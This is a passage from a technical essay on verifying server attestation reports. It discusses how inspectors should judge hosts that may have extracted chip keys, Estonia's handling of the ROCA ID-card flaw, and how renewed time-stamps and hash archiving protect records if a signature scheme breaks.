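Suppose inspectors find that a host has extracted the key of one server out of 1,000. The host says that a single employee did it as an experiment, but the inspectors suspect that the host extracted the other keys too. How many other servers they should doubt depends mostly on how much work each extra chip takes and on who had access to the chips. WireTap is quick enough that a host that had used it once could easily have used it on the whole cluster, so the inspectors would be right to doubt every unsealed server of that model that the host controls. They would have less reason to doubt servers in another country, unless the attack worked remotely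 or the inspectors accepted reports from any chip of that model.

Inspectors could reduce the doubt by examining a sample of chips if the attack leaves marks, as BadFuse does in the fuses of a Milan chip. If they examined 60 chips chosen at random and found no altered fuses, they could be about 95% confident that the host had used BadFuse on fewer than 5% of its chips. They could not tell whether the host had used voltage faults, since it could have removed the wiring.

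### Estonia's identity cards

In 2017, Estonia had to decide which records to doubt when researchers found that its identity cards had the ROCA flaw, which let an attacker compute a private key from the public one. According to *Important information for ID-card users*, a notice from the Estonian bank LHV, the researchers warned the authorities on 30 August. The flaw affected nearly 750,000 cards issued since October 2014.

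Nobody was known to have cracked a card. But Vaba Eesti Sõna, a newspaper for Estonians abroad, reported that police officials said they would have to close all the affected cards if the state's information authority confirmed that someone had cracked one. Cracking a key could take up to 100 core-years, and cracking all 750,000 could take 75 million, so an attacker would have had to choose a few valuable targets. Closing every card would still have made sense, because the owners couldn't know whom an attacker would choose.

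The state didn't shut down the cards immediately. In *Solving the Estonian ID-card Case*, the Estonian security company Cybernetica explains that some services accepted no other form of electronic identification. It thought that a shutdown would probably have pushed people towards less secure substitutes, and that replacing every card would have taken a long time. In the Estonian Information System Authority's *Study Summary Reveals No New Information Regarding ID Card*, a police official still saw no reason to suspend certificates after researchers published their findings.

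That changed on 2 November, when the government announced that it would suspend the certificates of up to 760,000 cards from midnight the next day, until their owners installed an update (*Estonia blocks electronic ID cards over identity-theft risk*, 2017). By the end of March 2018, owners had renewed nearly 494,000 cards, 95% of those used electronically (Estonia News, *Nearly 300,000 ID card certificates not renewed by March 31 deadline*). The state then voided the remaining certificates.

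Suspending and renewing certificates prevented future forgeries, but it could not show whether anyone had forged a signature in the previous three years. Time-stamps couldn't either, because the keys had been weak since the cards were made. A forger who knew of the flaw in 2016 could have had a false signature time-stamped in the normal way. As with the server whose host could have copied the key on delivery, there was no earlier period when the keys were known to be secure.

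In a separate Estonian case, a manufacturer had generated the keys of nearly 12,500 ID cards outside the chip, so whoever generated a key could sign without the card or its PIN. The state decided to cancel the certificates, but Margus Arm, who was in charge of electronic identity at the information authority, said that signatures already made with the cards were "legal and valid", including those in elections, and that he knew of no misuse (ID.ee, *The PBGB will replace nearly 12,500 ID-cards*).

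This was probably the right decision for Estonia. Nearly all the signatures must have been genuine, and cancelling them would have harmed the people who signed in good faith. Inspectors can't accept a host's earlier signatures on the same grounds, because the host is both the signer and the suspected forger. The lack of known misuse is also weak evidence that none occurred, since a signature made with a copied key looks like any other.

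Mets and Parsovs found another problem that inspectors could face. Estonian law voids any signature made while a certificate is suspended, but it lets the authorities lift a suspension. Someone could sign during the suspension and get a time-stamp after it ended, and the signature would look valid. Time-stamps can prove that a condition held at signing only if that condition, once lost, never returns, which is true of an algorithm's security but not of a certificate's validity. An inspecting body that suspended a server and later readmitted it could solve this by issuing a new nonce after readmission, because a report containing that nonce can't date from the suspension.

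### If the signature scheme itself breaks

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models. They named no algorithms, so it is unknown whether the weaknesses affect any signature scheme used for attestation. The companies said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US post-quantum standards, which are newer algorithms meant to resist quantum computers.

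Someone who broke a signature scheme could forge signatures without access to a chip. Any archived report signed with that scheme could then be a backdated forgery, whichever vendor made the chip, unless someone had deposited its hash or securely time-stamped it before the break. Revoking keys would not help, because replacement keys in the same scheme would be no safer.

A host might gain little from an expensive mathematical attack, because it can already tap the memory bus of many servers cheaply. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, makes a similar comparison for TPMs. He guesses that extracting a TPM's key costs at most a few tens of thousands of dollars, and reasons that a weak key in a TPM is probably still safer than a strong key on a disk if breaking the weak key costs more than extracting it.

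The break would matter more to outsiders, who can't open the host's servers. A rival government could forge a report that incriminated the host. A guilty host could also dismiss a genuine report as a forgery, and inspectors could refute that claim only if they had anchored the report before the break.

Renewed time-stamps can extend this protection. Adams and colleagues recommend them because no authority's key stays safe forever. Suppose the report of March 2025 has a token signed with an older scheme. In January 2027 the inspectors collect the report, its certificates, the revocation lists from the time and the old token. They hash the whole bundle and obtain a new token for the hash, signed with a post-quantum scheme. If someone breaks the older scheme in 2028, a verifier first checks the new token, which shows that the bundle existed in January 2027, before anyone could forge the signatures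 inside it.

An inspecting body has to renew its archive before the break, and outsiders don't know how much time they have. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses "have always existed" in the underlying mathematics, and they are withholding the exact dates of their discoveries. Another state could have found the same weaknesses earlier and said nothing. Both companies plan to move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, and an inspecting body would have good reason to renew its archive at least as quickly.

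A token from January 2027 would come too late to guard against someone who already knew of a break in 2026. A plain hash that the inspectors had filed in March 2025 would still work, because it depends only on the hash function and on nobody having altered the file, not on a signature. If the hash function began to look weak, the inspectors would have to rehash the full reports with a stronger one while the old hashes were still reliable.

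Existing hardware will keep producing reports that need this treatment. Garrett writes that most TPMs more than a couple of years old support only RSA-2048 and P-256 keys, neither of which is in the post-quantum standards. Inspectors would need to lodge the hash of each new TPM report from servers with these chips as soon as the report arrived.
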